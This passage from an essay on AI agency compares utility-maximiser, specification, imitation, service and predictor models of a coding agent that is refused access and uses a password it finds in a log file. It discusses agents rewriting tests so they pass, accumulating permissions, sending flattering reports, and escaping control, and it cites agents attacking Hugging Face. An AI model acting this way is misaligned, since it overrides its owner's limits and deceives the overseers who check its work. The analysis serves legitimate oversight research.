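where *x* is what it will observe at each step and *z* is the hidden state of the world. The first sum measures how surprising the agent's observations would be if *g* were a forecast. An animal whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and does something to warm up. The second sum is the amount of information that the agent expects its observations to give it about the hidden state.

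Minimising the first sum alone is the same as maximising expected utility with U = Σ log *g*(*x*), and Levine points out that we can write any bounded utility function over observations in this form. A utility maximiser seeks information only when it might improve a later decision. The active predictor differs because the second sum makes it value information directly, which is a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation.

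Suppose the agent thinks the refusal is equally likely to be a fault or a prohibition. It can ask the owner, but the answer will arrive too late to affect the repair. Learning the answer is worth log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose *g* gives probability 0.9 to passing the tests and 0.1 to failing them, and the time spent asking lowers the chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.7. The first sum then rises by 0.1 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), or about 0.22. If the agent learns about the same amount from the tests either way, the predictor asks, because 0.69 is more than 0.22, but the utility maximiser doesn't. An agent that never gave up anything for knowledge it couldn't use would be evidence against this model.

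The information term also helps to answer the old objection that an agent minimising surprise relative to its own predictions would seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there. Goals about observations seem to raise a more pressing problem for coding agents, because an agent that aims to see the tests pass can achieve this by rewriting them. A utility function over the state of the program avoids this problem, at least in theory.

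### The predictions side by side

| Model | What the agent does after the refusal | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | Uses the password if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss | The choice changes with the wording but not with the odds or the stakes |
| Function with a specification | Whatever the specification lays down | The agent breaks a clear instruction, unless we call this a bug |
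| Learned patterns | Whatever usually follows messages like this one | The choice follows the stakes and ignores the wording, even in a rewired machine |
| Responsive agency | Works on the problem while the task lasts | The agent saves the password for later jobs or continues after the owner cancels |
| Bounded optimality | Applies a quick rule that suits most refusals | A bad rule survives long optimisation although an equally cheap one is clearly better |
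| Active predictor | Tries to find out why, even at some cost to the repair | The agent never pays for knowledge it can't use |

Several of these models could be true of one agent. Training might give it habits, many of them copied from people, that are close to the best its hardware allows, and the owner's prompt might determine when the agent uses them. The utility model makes predictions that clearly conflict with the pattern model's about wording and with the active predictor's about useless information, so those are the disagreements worth testing.

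The closest real case is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents often noted that the attack was outside their task but rarely stopped for that reason. This is evidence against expecting agents to stick to a specification. It doesn't help much in choosing among the other models, because nobody varied the wording, the odds and the stakes separately.

### What is lost without the utility model

Without the utility model, an owner has little basis for predicting what an agent will do in untested situations. Suppose the owner moves the coding agent to a hospital, where access refusals protect patients' records and nothing resembles its training. A specification written for payment programs may not cover this, and the pattern model can only base predictions on what the new messages look like. If the owner has good reason to think that the agent values only the finished program, the utility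 model predicts that it will open the records whenever doing so helps enough. This prediction may be wrong, because it also depends on what the agent believes, but the owner can check it.

Designers can also use the maximiser model as a worst case. Suppose there are 200 ways round the refusal and the owner has blocked all but one. An agent that tries one at random gets through in one run out of 200 on average, so a test of 50 runs has a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A capable maximiser that knew the machine would use the unblocked way immediately. An owner who designs for a maximiser therefore has to find that way and block it, but doesn't have to believe that the agent is a maximiser.

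If the agent uses three of its four remaining hours to seek access that would raise its chance of success by 0.01, most of us would call that a mistake, and the utility model explains why. Describing the behaviour as a learned pattern only lets us call it common or rare. Foster suggests judging an agent by whether its decisions were reasonable given what it knew and could do, and Russell and Subramanian judge a program against the others its machine could have run. Both standards seem fairer to a real system than perfect rationality, but both need some measure of which results are better, and Russell and Subramanian use a utility function for this.

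An owner who stopped modelling the system as a utility maximiser would also lose an early warning. Wider access helps with most repairs, so a maximiser has a reason to collect more permissions than its present job needs. *The Resource Frame* accepts this reasoning for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them. Without the maximiser model, the owner might dismiss an unexplained extra line in the settings file as harmless.

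### What is lost by keeping it

Relying on the utility model also has drawbacks. A strict maximiser with no ties to break does the same thing whenever its situation and beliefs are the same, so one clean test would be enough for each situation. Real AI systems make erratic errors on long tasks. If the coding agent uses the password in 2 per cent of its runs for no reason that anyone can find, one test has a 98 per cent chance of missing it, and even 100 tests have a 13 per cent chance. Adding random mistakes to the utility model deals with some of this, but it doesn't explain why one style of message should produce more mistakes than another.

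The utility model gives an owner no reason to ask what sort of character the job description suggests, but the imitation model does. Bengio and colleagues warn that operators can't foresee every context in which people will use a model, or every persona that those contexts will bring out. Telling the agent to act as a ruthless troubleshooter who never takes no for an answer might affect its use of the password more than any change in the odds.

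The model may also lead people to overlook some designs. Drexler observes that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Theorists removed human values and limits from it but kept the role of a mind that guides decisions, which he calls a "mind-shaped slot". People who start from this model ask what the AI wants, and may never ask whether a single system should make the decisions.

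*The Resource Frame* describes an alternative resembling a large organisation. Some systems draw up competing plans, people choose between them, other systems carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, and a further group monitors the results. Here, the refusal would go back to whoever chose the plan. The system doing the repair could have any level of intelligence, because the arrangement limits its authority, not its ability. Drexler grants that this reduces risk without removing it. One reason is that a limit on authority works only if something enforces it, as the password in the log file illustrates.

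He also thinks the creature frame directs attention to the wrong dangers. Social media feeds have caused addiction and polarisation by doing what their makers selected them for, with no goals of their own. A coding agent might similarly develop a habit of delivering confident reports that owners like to read. An owner watching only for an agent that steals passwords or acquires extra computers could miss this habit for a long time.

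### Degrees of agency

How far each model applies depends on the system. Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency, and a system can have more or less of each. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be highly intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else favours either. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to estimate probabilities lacks it, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category has a preference. Intelligence covers both knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

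By this measure the translator knows a lot about language but has few affordances and little goal-directedness, so the specification model suits it well. The coding agent has a fair amount of all three. Refusing it access to the database reduces its affordances but not its knowledge or goal-directedness. It regains those affordances when it finds the password, which shows how hard they are to limit on a machine full of files. Bengio and colleagues add that confining a system to the internet restricts it less than it may seem, because human hackers can achieve a lot there and many leaders could do their whole job remotely.

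Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to escape human control, so eliminating any one of them would deal with most of the danger. This is plausible if a pillar is eliminated completely. But if each pillar is a matter of degree, developers will usually only manage to reduce it, which gives much weaker assurance. Bengio and colleagues seem to recognise this, because their proposed "Scientist AI", which only estimates the probabilities of answers, restricts two pillars for redundancy. They also acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do and then acting on the answers.

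Another dimension is how consistently an agent weighs its goals. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. Someone who keeps changing how much weight each gets will undo with one action what they achieved with the last. The coding agent could undermine itself in this way if it asked the owner for access and then, while tidying up, deleted the log the owner needed to decide whether to grant it.

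Shea argues that the risk of inconsistency grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex, and that engineers will have to build consistency into their agents or train them to have it. He also notes that accounts of agency based on behaviour assume some consistency. This seems especially true of the utility model. A perfect maximiser would be fully consistent, and the model will probably fit better as developers make agents more consistent.

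### Purposes from outside

Even a consistent agent may be pursuing somebody else's purposes. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. The deep difference, in his view, is that an AI agent's purposes are imposed from outside, whereas an organism has its own. Shea holds that this is true of current AI systems even when they pursue goals that conflict with ours. He thinks AI could develop purposes of its own and already sees tiny hints of this, but he also thinks people can still choose to build ever more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purpose.

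Shea's distinction between imposed purposes and an agent's own purposes fits well with Drexler's idea of responsive agency, and it matters for the ethics and welfare of AI. It is less helpful to the owner of the payment database, because an agent that uses the password does the same damage whether its purpose was imposed or its own. An imposed purpose also need not come from a person, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got their goal from another agent. The distinction would matter more after the task ends if only an agent with its own purposes had a reason to carry on.

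### The burden of proof

Drexler also thinks the burden of proof is heavier for people who believe that capability brings danger. According to *The Resource Frame*, they must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas he only has to show that some designs and ways of developing them keep capable systems bounded and steerable.

This argument is correct against anyone who holds that advanced AI must turn into an open-ended maximiser, since one good counterexample would refute that claim. But many of his opponents claim less. Grace argues only that there is some pressure towards coherence. The framing in Drexler's 2019 report fits this weaker claim better. Drexler granted that people had argued persuasively that rational, mind-like systems are an attractor, meaning that designs may drift towards them, and asked how much of the space of possible designs is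 subject to that drift. A single design that doesn't drift is little help in answering that question.

The existence claim also needs an example that is both bounded and highly capable. The translator is bounded but can't run a project. Coding agents can do long projects, but some have broken out of the bounds people set for them. On safety, the burden of proof partly shifts to anyone who offers services as a safety plan, because safe services don't stop other people from building unsafe agents. They have to defend something close to a universal claim, that nobody will build such an agent or that others can contain any that appears.

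A more basic objection from some critics is that "service" is too loose a category to support predictions. One critic argued in an online discussion that expected utility maximisers form a fairly compact group, while "service" covers everything from image classifiers to systems that plan strategy or do AI research, and that the later examples start to resemble the agents Drexler wants to avoid. A participant more sympathetic to Drexler replied that "maximiser" isn't a precise category either, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. The critic answered that the term was meant to describe how a system thinks internally, but admitted that this would still include systems that care only about abstract worlds or short periods of time.

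The reply shows that both categories are loose, but this doesn't make "service" any more predictive. Two coding agents that each work on one program for eight hours with one budget are both services by definition, even if one reports the refusal and the other uses the password. This weakens forecasts about services in general, such as the hope that defensive services will be ready before dangerous agents appear, though it doesn't affect Drexler's claim that some services are both capable and safe. The critic expected dangerous agents to come first, because many services that reduce risk seem to need broad reasoning, while a narrow solver of technical problems can be enough to increase it. To decide between these forecasts, we would have to divide services into kinds and work out how they depend on each other, and the critic doubted that anyone could do this far in advance.
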